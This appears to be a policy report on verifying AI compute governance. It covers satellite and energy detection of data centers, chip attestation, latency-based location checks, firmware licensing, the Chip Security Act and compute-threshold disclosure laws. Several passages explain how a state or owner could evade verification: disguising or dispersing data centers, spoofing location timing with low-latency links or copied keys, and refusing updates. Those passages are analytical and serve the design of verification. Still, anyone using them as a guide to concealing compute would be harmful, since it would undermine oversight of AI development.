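A site like this would pass 10^26 FLOP in less than two days. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would halve the total to about 3 × 10^27. The type of chip matters more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, partly because it assumes that about a quarter of the racks are empty. A gigawatt site with the same ratio would manage about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch expects a 2 GW Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, to hold 4.2 million H100-equivalents when it is finished in late 2028. Half of that site could perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

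The results differ by a factor of six, but even the lowest is above 10^27 FLOP, the highest level at which any of the four proposed international agreements would ban training. An outsider can therefore be quite wrong about the chips at a gigawatt site and still correctly conclude that the site could be used to break the rule, while the same errors about a 20 MW site could change the conclusion.

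### How much of the world's compute outsiders have found

Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI's published sites hold 15% of the world's AI chips. That figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. By September 2026 the project covered 86 sites and 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest estimate, for 3 December, is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

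Epoch AI now counts 99 sites on the list, with a combined 20.4 GW of total power capacity. The share tripled in a year partly because the researchers covered more sites and partly because a few very large sites grew quickly. Abilene alone went from 127,000 H100-equivalents to about a million.

Most of the missing half is probably unlisted rather than hidden. Epoch generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and prioritizes the largest. It acknowledges that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Their owners are often known companies, which a reporting rule could reach. The count of unlisted chips is therefore a poor estimate of how many someone is hiding.

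### Where detection stops working

In 2025, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that identifies data centers in satellite images of buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center in its sample above 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites are thin evidence that small data centers escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their own 10 MW detection limit depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

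A search needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. The United States has about six million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 6,000 false alarms, several times the number of large data centers in the world. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends using satellite and infrared images mainly in combination with inspections of suspect sites.

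Koopmanschap and Barten explain the 10 MW limit through cooling equipment. The last column below applies the assumptions of the gigawatt calculation to their facility sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | What it could be confused with | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays | Very little | 7 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of its size | 7 × 10^25 |
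| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 7 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small condensers beside a 12-meter container | Millions of ordinary buildings | 7 × 10^23 |

Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them is unusual. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers that look like a hotel's, and one with 100 has cooling much like the packaged air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures but show only the same exteriors, so they help only a little, and a state can close its airspace to them.

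*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests monitoring energy use to find undeclared data centers, since more computation takes more electricity. A data center's demand stays unusually flat day and night, while most commercial buildings use far less after people go home. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also have flat demand, so they can look similar in electricity records. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of over 10 GW, some as large as 500 MW.

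The number of candidates also grows quickly as the minimum size falls. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. There are too many above 0.1 MW to inspect within a year or two. The estimates probably leave out some Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves. A 0.1 MW load looks like that of a medium-sized business, of which there are millions. Investigators can see electricity records only if the utility cooperates, which a hostile government would forbid.

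A site at the megawatt limit will also hold more compute each year. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, but the record for compute has doubled every seven, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A 10 MW site with Abilene's chips has about 8,700 H100-equivalents. With the compute per megawatt that Epoch expects at Shackelford County in 2028, the same site would have 21,000 and could pass 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A site barely large enough for Clymer's program to find would then be able to do a training run that only a few companies could afford in 2024.

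### Hiding a site on purpose

These limits apply to data centers that nobody has tried to hide. Generating electricity on site is the simplest way to stay out of utility records. At least three of the seven American Stargate sites will use their own gas plants, though their purpose is to avoid long waits for a grid connection. Gas plants are easy to see, however. Cleanview, a market-data firm, found permits for 360 MW of gas turbines at Abilene and followed their construction in satellite images for 13 months. A secret site would have no public permit, but it would still need turbines, exhaust stacks and a large supply of fuel.

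Other methods are meant to hide the building. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) compared three of them for a site of 100,000 H100s, which would need about 150 MW. They think the easiest is to put the chips in what looks like an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention. Underground sites, in old mines or new caverns, are also plausible, because a government could pass off the digging as mining or civil works. Both kinds of site still have to release their heat, though. A real steelworks or power station would presumably make better cover, because observers expect it to be hot.

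The seabed is a poor place to hide a large data center, even though the site would be hard to detect once running. In waters with a normal current, 150 to 200 MW of heat released 35 meters down would be indistinguishable from natural temperature changes at the surface. A listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to pick up the hum of the transformers, usually inside the other country's territorial waters. But large training runs need constant repairs, which would be difficult underwater. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and technicians often fix such faults by unplugging and reconnecting parts by hand. Building the site would also require some of the world's 20 to 30 ships that can lay large power cables, and outsiders can track those ships.

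Someone could also hide chips in a known data center. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists undeclared chips in ordinary server rooms, in areas that supposedly contain none, and in secret rooms. An owner who declares 20,000 chips and installs 30,000 will have more cooling than expected, but a 50% difference is close to the normal error of estimates based on cooling.

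Dividing chips among many small sites is probably the greatest threat to outside detection. A hundred sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would have as much computing power as one site of 100,000, and each would look like a hotel from above. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers work effectively as one, and point out that a ban on large runs would push violators towards this approach. Developers now prefer a few huge sites because training is easier there, so current practice is a poor guide to how someone would cheat. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for secret data centers.

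Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They estimate a rough upper limit of about a million chips worldwide with no traceable owner. That limit is not very reassuring, since a million H100-equivalents could perform nearly 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, but it is unlikely that one actor holds all of them.

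### How much notice construction gives

An ordinary large site gives more than a year's warning before it opens. Abilene's first building opened about 16 months after land clearing began, and Horinger's first building took 20 months. Among the sites Epoch AI was tracking in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power ranged from 1 year, at Colossus 2, to 3.6 years.

The useful warning time is shorter, because training can start before a site is finished. Abilene's first building alone could have passed 10^26 FLOP in under two weeks, more than a year before the last building was due to open. Cleared land also doesn't show how many buildings will follow or whether they will hold AI chips. Chillers remove much of that uncertainty, but at Abilene they were in place only about three months before the first building was running.

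Companies can cut the time further by converting an existing building. xAI said it installed its 100,000-chip Memphis cluster in a disused appliance factory in 122 days. Someone watching only for new construction would have missed the start of that project, although the cooling equipment and generators outside soon made it visible.

Gigawatt data centers take so long to build that nearly every site that could train a model in 2027 is already standing or under construction, so a government can draw up a fairly complete list now. A developer that decided in early 2027 to build a new gigawatt site from bare ground would probably not finish before 2028.

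### Seeing that a site is running, but not what it runs

Outsiders can often tell whether a finished data center is working. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses coloured smears over the cooling towers in satellite images as evidence that the fans are turning. The smears appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, and the fans move in between. Water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside are further evidence. Epoch also concluded from the cooling that two of the Horinger campus's three zones had the capacity typical of AI work and the third did not.

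Thermal images can show activity more directly. In January 2026 the satellite company SatVu released a thermal image, at 3.5 meters per pixel, of a large bitcoin-mining campus in Rockdale, Texas. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes heat from the campus's cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. An equally active AI site would look much the same in a thermal image, so an analyst would need other evidence, such as company statements, to tell the two apart.

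Outside images of an AI data center don't show whether it is running training or inference, because the same chips need the same chillers and substation for both. They also don't show whether the site is sharing a training run with another site hundreds of kilometers away.

Outsiders often don't know who is using the chips, because cloud contracts are secret. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over an adjacent 900 MW site, also built by Crusoe. Someone following the project only by satellite would have seen construction continue next door and could reasonably have assumed the new chips were for OpenAI.

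## Using the firmware and management features chips already have

Satellite images show buildings but not the chips inside, so they can't reveal whether chips have been moved. The chips themselves can supply some of that information. Nvidia's data center chips since the H100 support remote attestation and other security features. Nvidia built these for cloud customers, but governments could also use them to check that exported chips stay in approved countries. A more drastic proposal would make a chip stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence.

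### What a chip already contains

When an H100 starts, a small security chip on the same board checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's digital signature. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) cites an Nvidia product document that also describes rollback protection, which records the oldest firmware version the chip will accept so the owner can't return to an older version with a known flaw.

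Remote attestation relies on a secret key that Nvidia fuses into each chip at the factory. A checker sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a report on its firmware that includes the number and is signed with the key. The checker then compares the signature with the manufacturer's records. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't replay an old report.

Servers and chips have six features that matter here:

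| Feature | What it does | Who controls it now |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and secure boot | Block firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed | Nvidia holds the signing key, and the owner decides when to update |
| Unique device key | Gives each chip an identity that is hard to copy | Nvidia installs it |
| Remote attestation | Confirms the chip's identity and firmware to someone elsewhere | The owner or tenant requests it, and Nvidia runs a checking service |
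| Confidential computing | Encrypts a customer's work so that the data center operator can't read it | The operator offers it, and the customer chooses to use it |
| Usage telemetry | Measures load, power, temperature and memory traffic | The operator |
| Remote management controller | Lets staff restart a server or update its firmware from a distance, using a separate small computer inside it | The operator, with software from the server's maker |

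No government controls any of these. Nvidia's signing key is the most powerful of them because the company could use it to release firmware with new restrictions, but Nvidia can't make owners of existing chips install that firmware.

Confidential computing is of limited use for overseeing training runs, which use thousands of chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, noted that Nvidia's version didn't yet work across several chips, though the company had suggested adding this to its next generation.

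AMD's chips probably have similar security processors. Google is a harder case because it designs its TPUs and mostly runs them itself, so one company would sign the firmware, operate the chips and report on them. According to Epoch AI, TPUs make up nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute.

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends tracking chips by timing their replies. Satellite navigation is a poor way to track them because its signals often don't reach inside data centers and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

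A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, measures the round trip and halves it to get the one-way time. Signals travel through glass fibre at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, which is two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so:

**maximum distance (km) = one-way time (ms) × 200**

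Suppose a Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. IAPS's real network measurements gave a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 kilometers from Osaka, which rules out China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance to 4,848 kilometers. A circle of that radius around Osaka contains all of Japan and much of China, so the measurement can't establish where the chip is.

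The estimates are far above the real distances of about 400 kilometers to Tokyo and 1,360 to Shanghai because internet traffic takes detours and waits at busy junctions. In the worst cases the method gives no information. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, which works out at 35,600 kilometers, farther apart than any two places on Earth. A slow reply is therefore only a reason to investigate, although a fast one does show that a chip is close to the landmark.

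An owner who delays the chip's replies only makes the chip look farther away, so it fails the check. Faster replies would make it look closer, and IAPS worried about dark fibre, private cables without the usual detours. But even through a perfectly straight cable from Shanghai to Osaka, a signal would take 6.8 milliseconds, which still gives the true distance of 1,360 kilometers. A laser or radio link close to the vacuum speed of light could cut the time to about 4.5 milliseconds, and the chip would then appear to be 907 kilometers away and pass. IAPS doubted that such links would be practical, since converting the signal at each end takes time.

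A regulator could defeat that trick by using the vacuum speed in the formula, but the maximum distance calculated for the legitimate chip in Tokyo would then be 1,400 kilometers, which reaches into China. IAPS's experiments suggested that more than half of legitimate chips might fail such a test. It is more practical to accept the small risk that someone uses expensive laser links.

IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks would cover the world and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) is more cautious, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warning that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and that physical inspectors follow up on leads.

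Timing also can't locate a chip that is switched off. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that regulators would see little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when they are vulnerable to theft. A chip that never replies could be broken, in storage or in China. Someone would need a registry of where each chip should be, and enough staff to ask about those that don't reply.

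### Nvidia's own monitoring software

Nvidia already has software that does some of this. Nvidia first described it as an optional service that customers install to track power use, faults and performance across many chips. The company told Wccftech, a hardware news site, that the software could also indicate which country a chip was operating in. Nvidia has since made the service generally available as Fleet Intelligence.

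The customer installs a small program called an agent on each server to send readings to Nvidia's cloud. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses those readings and communication delays to assess whether a chip is at an authorized site. According to Converge Digest, the service is free, the agent's code is public and the agent can't change the machine's settings.

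Nvidia later made the software mandatory for some cloud providers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States must install Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will use it to confirm the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, and also plans physical checks after delivery. Nvidia hasn't said what happens to a provider that refuses.

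Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. If they were all Blackwells, the generation installed at Abilene, they would equal about 255,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over 1% of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate. The new requirement will raise that share, but it doesn't apply to chips in the United States, which matter most for overseeing American developers.

The agent also runs on the customer's server, so much of what Nvidia receives depends on software that the customer controls. Attestation helps because the chip itself signs the report. However, the service supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, as Converge Digest notes. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can send readings through the service but not a signed proof of identity, even though the H100 has the hardware for attestation.

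Nvidia is also checking its own customers, so it has a commercial reason to overlook problems at a large buyer. CSET's proposal for a certified third party would avoid this conflict of interest.

### Licences that expire

Petrie designed a firmware update, called offline licensing, that would stop people from using a chip without a licence, which locating the chip doesn't do. Each licence is a small file that names one chip and contains a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the steps of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key, so the chip can check the signature without contacting anyone.

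The process has four steps:

1. At startup, the chip looks in its memory for a licence that names it, has a valid signature and has a higher serial number than any it has used before.
2. If it finds none, it does no computing and asks for a licence.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number, so nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

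Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. An H100 runs at a little under 2 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about six days. A regulator that wanted to halt a cluster would stop issuing licences. Owners could save up licences, so Petrie would have the regulator issue new ones only after receiving a signed report that the old ones were used.

Recording the serial numbers is the step most likely to cause trouble. The safest place to record them is in microscopic fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and Petrie thought an H100 might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits there. With 100 bits and one licence per bit, each licence would need to last about 18 days to cover five years of use. The regulator's decision to stop a chip could then take more than two weeks to have any effect. In the simplest version, a chip also loses the rest of its licence when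 it loses power, so 100 bits would allow only 100 restarts. Faults are frequent in large clusters, so chips there might use up their restarts too soon.

Petrie offers an alternative in which the chip creates a new random request each time it starts and the regulator signs it. This method needs no permanent record, but the owner must contact the regulator at every restart.

He estimated in April 2024 that engineers could build a demonstration in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that in the best case the update could reach new and existing chips within a year. Purpose-built hardware would take two to four years. The estimate was rough because Nvidia doesn't publish the relevant details of its chips, and it assumed that the manufacturer would cooperate.

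### What is ready and what needs new silicon

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) sorts 20 governance mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some are deployable now. Near-term mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Others still need research and development, and the least mature are speculative. The ratings for uses of chip features are less encouraging than Petrie's timetable:

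| Use | Chips it can reach | Rating in April 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks by timing replies | H100 and later Nvidia chips, probably AMD's too | Near-term | Landmark servers and a software update |
| Nvidia's fleet monitoring | Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, with attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Not rated | Wider installation and independent checks |
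| Licences built on existing security features | H100 and later, if secure memory has room | Near-term against cooperative owners, research needed against hostile ones | A finished update and legal authority |
| Attesting a whole training run | No chips at the scale of a leading run | Research needed | Confidential computing across thousands of chips |
| Counting FLOP in a way the owner can't alter | New chips | Research needed | Protected meters |
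| Approval by several governments before a run starts | New chips | Speculative | A prototype |

The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and data traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls them the weakest basis for metering a dishonest owner's chips, because engineers designed them for finding faults and software can access them. They are good enough for cooperative operators that want to report accurate figures. A protected meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, by one estimate cited in the paper, and another four years to come into wide use.

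For a government worried about 2027 or 2028, the remaining options are checks on a chip's identity and rough location. Licensing would be possible only if Nvidia started work very soon.

### How owners could defeat these features

Most of the features protect a chip's owner, or the owner's customers, against outsiders. Under oversight, however, the person holding the chip may be the one trying to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a RAND study's warning that the H100's protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". With enough time, skill and equipment, an attacker could interfere with the circuits that measure usage, or try to extract the secret key. An attacker who copied a Shanghai chip's key to a machine in Tokyo could defeat the timing check.

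A state could carry out this kind of attack by opening chips one at a time in a specialist laboratory, but the cost makes it impractical for 10,000 chips. The bigger risk is a method that works cheaply on every chip once someone has found it. Software flaws can often be exploited this way, and a flaw in one signed firmware version could be useful for years to anyone whose chips still accept that version.

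Nvidia's experience gives some reason for caution. In 2021 it limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards, and within weeks it accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit on one model. Researchers have also published a series of attacks on Intel's secure computing feature, SGX, although Intel had strong commercial reasons to make it safe.

An owner can also refuse an update. New chips could leave the factory with licensing firmware, but a chip bought last year keeps working on its old firmware. Petrie suggests that governments compel updates where they can. Elsewhere, they could make updating a condition of easier approval for future chip purchases, or Nvidia could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives might persuade a Malaysian cloud provider that wants more chips next year, but they would not affect smuggled chips, whose owners have no warranty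 to lose and won't apply for export licences.

These weaknesses matter less for a company with a lot to lose. A publicly traded cloud provider is unlikely to attack its own chips to falsify a location report, because it would lose its chip supply if the attempt failed. Existing features are therefore reasonable for checking companies that are honest or mildly dishonest, but they are poorly suited to restraining a hostile government.

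### The argument over hidden controls

For a long time, Nvidia's public position was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company worries that hackers or hostile governments could use any built-in means of tracking or disabling a chip. In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Joseph Hoefer similarly argues that location tracking would create new vulnerabilities and impose large costs on American firms while doing little to stop Chinese AI companies. He prefers stricter vetting of customers and resellers.

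On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Foreign buyers can't easily check this, because Nvidia keeps most of its firmware secret and holds the key that signs new versions.

The strongest reply is that location checks add little risk, provided that their code is open to inspection and does nothing else. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes them as revealing roughly how far away a chip could be, not its exact position or the data it is processing. An attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify some distances but couldn't read a customer's model or shut down the chip.

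Licensing is much harder to defend to a foreign buyer. A regulator can disable a chip by withholding its next licence, even without a remote connection that can switch it off. A cyberattack that kept the licensing office offline for long enough would also stop honest owners' chips. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three, which would make it harder to steal the power to issue licences but wouldn't settle which governments should hold it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities with their governments' consent and can't disable one remotely. China would be very unlikely to let Washington disable its chips when no state has given nuclear inspectors a comparable power.

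This also makes a firmware licence a weak tool for a US-only policy. If buyers believe that a foreign government can turn off their chips, some will choose Huawei, even if its chips perform considerably worse. Licensing only chips inside the United States would avoid that problem and reach the largest developers, but neither export law nor the information powers of the Defense Production Act provides the legal basis it would need.

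### Where the Chip Security Act stands

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify that advanced chips remain in approved places. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Nvidia's decision three weeks later to impose Fleet Intelligence on overseas neoclouds makes it hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

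The bill is now close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the defense bill contained it and that the administration hadn't endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final text. Both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

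The Act leaves the method to the Commerce Department. Under the version that a House committee approved in March, which Rehman (2026) examined in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. It would have to use techniques already feasible on the date of enactment, which favors methods like reply timing over those that need new chip designs. Rehman objects that periodic inspections give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive, and that a year is too long. If the president signs the bill this December, the requirement might not apply until December 2027.

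The Act can't be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, such as "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the Act, quotes this clause but claims that the Act prohibits kill switches. Commerce couldn't use this law to impose Petrie's licences, but the clause wouldn't stop a manufacturer from adding them voluntarily. It also doesn't address whether BIS could demand them under its other export powers.

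The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not cover an H100 that has been in a Johor data center since 2024 until the owner sold or moved the chip, and it would not cover chips that never leave the United States.

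## Disclosure of training compute by AI developers

An AI developer knows roughly how much computation went into each of its models because it planned and paid for the training. Cloud providers and satellite analysts see only part of this. The most direct way for a government to learn the total is to require the developer to report it, which takes a legal duty and a form but no new technology.

A law can set a training compute threshold and impose requirements, such as publishing a safety plan, on developers whose models pass it. It can also require developers to disclose how much compute they used in training. Four laws now set such thresholds: the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Only the EU's also requires developers to disclose the amount, and only to officials.

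### What the four laws require

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large runs months ahead, the notice should arrive before training ends. The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the total FLOP and the training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Officials must keep it confidential. The Commission publishes a list of systemic-risk models, so outsiders can infer that a listed model probably passed 10^25 FLOP, but not by how much.

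California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. It took effect in January 2026, three months after the governor signed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Developers must publish information about each new frontier model, including its release date, languages and intended uses, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and, about every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Neither the published information nor the summaries sent to the state have to include training compute, so a company could comply without disclosing how far its model exceeds the threshold.

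New York's RAISE Act is now close to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under it. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the same 10^26 definition and a start date of 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original.

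Illinois was the third state to adopt this legislative model, and it added a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2027, a large developer can't develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the statement must include the developer's names, offices, main owners and contacts, along with "all the information required by the Agency", meaning the state's emergency management agency. The agency could try to use that phrase to add training compute to the form, though a developer would argue that the law already lists what belongs there.

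| Law | Threshold | Who receives information | FLOP figure disclosed? | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, national authorities on request | To officials only | August 2025 for new models, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public, Office of Emergency Services | No | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
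| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Public, state regulators | Not in the California-style terms, though rules could add it | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Public, emergency management agency, attorney general | No, unless the agency adds it | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are available in the three states, which includes every major developer in the world.

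### Whether federal law will override the states

A federal law could override the state duties, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law, and the proposals that Lau and colleagues described on 1 December had not become law. Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

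The proposals differ in how much state law they would override. A draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Trahan, a Democrat, is now reworking their FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Lau and colleagues report. Anthropic's own draft bill would override some state laws, including California's. A sweeping override looks less likely than it did in June because Democrats will take over both chambers of Congress in January. The state laws also have Republican support in places. The Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for one of them, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

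A pending bipartisan House bill would have the Federal Trade Commission write transparency rules requiring AI developers to disclose, among many other things, details of the computing power used in training, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

### What goes into the count

Developers can add up a model's training compute in several ways, so a threshold of 10^26 operations is less exact than it sounds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, notes that there is no agreed standard and that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the main run before post-training. The AI Act's count is much wider. It covers everything meant to improve the model before release, explicitly including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training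 material written by another AI model). The state laws count the original run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

An invented model shows how much this can matter:

| Computation | Amount (FLOP) | Final run only | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
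| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Runs the developer abandoned | 2 × 10^25 | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| **Total** | **1.3 × 10^26** | **6 × 10^25** | **9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26** | **1.1 × 10^26** |

The developer passes the EU threshold under any of these counts. California's law covers it only if the total includes the compute used to generate the synthetic data, and the statute doesn't mention synthetic data.

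**Reinforcement learning** counts under all four laws, but how much of it counts is open to dispute. For long tasks, most of the computation can go into inference, which produces the answers to be rewarded. A developer that reported only the weight updates would then give a much smaller total. The state wording, "computing for" reinforcement learning, is better read as covering both inference and weight updates.

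Failed runs are easier to classify, because a run whose weights the developer discards didn't train the released model. But they can be a large part of what a company spends. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments, not the final runs of released models. So a company could greatly increase its research without any of it appearing in a training total.

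Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model may take only 10^24 FLOP to train and still perform almost as well on many tasks. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version follows California on which models are covered, and California's law has no clause on distillation. The final version therefore seems to have dropped the clause, which is a pity because distillation is the easiest way to stay under the compute threshold.

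Rules for **fine-tuning another company's model** must determine which company is responsible. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the company that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 3 × 10^25. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a start-up that fine-tunes a large open model isn't covered. A draft in the Illinois General Assembly explicitly made the original developer not responsible for an unaffiliated company's modified version, and made that company responsible if it met the definition of a developer itself. The version the legislature passed does not include this language.

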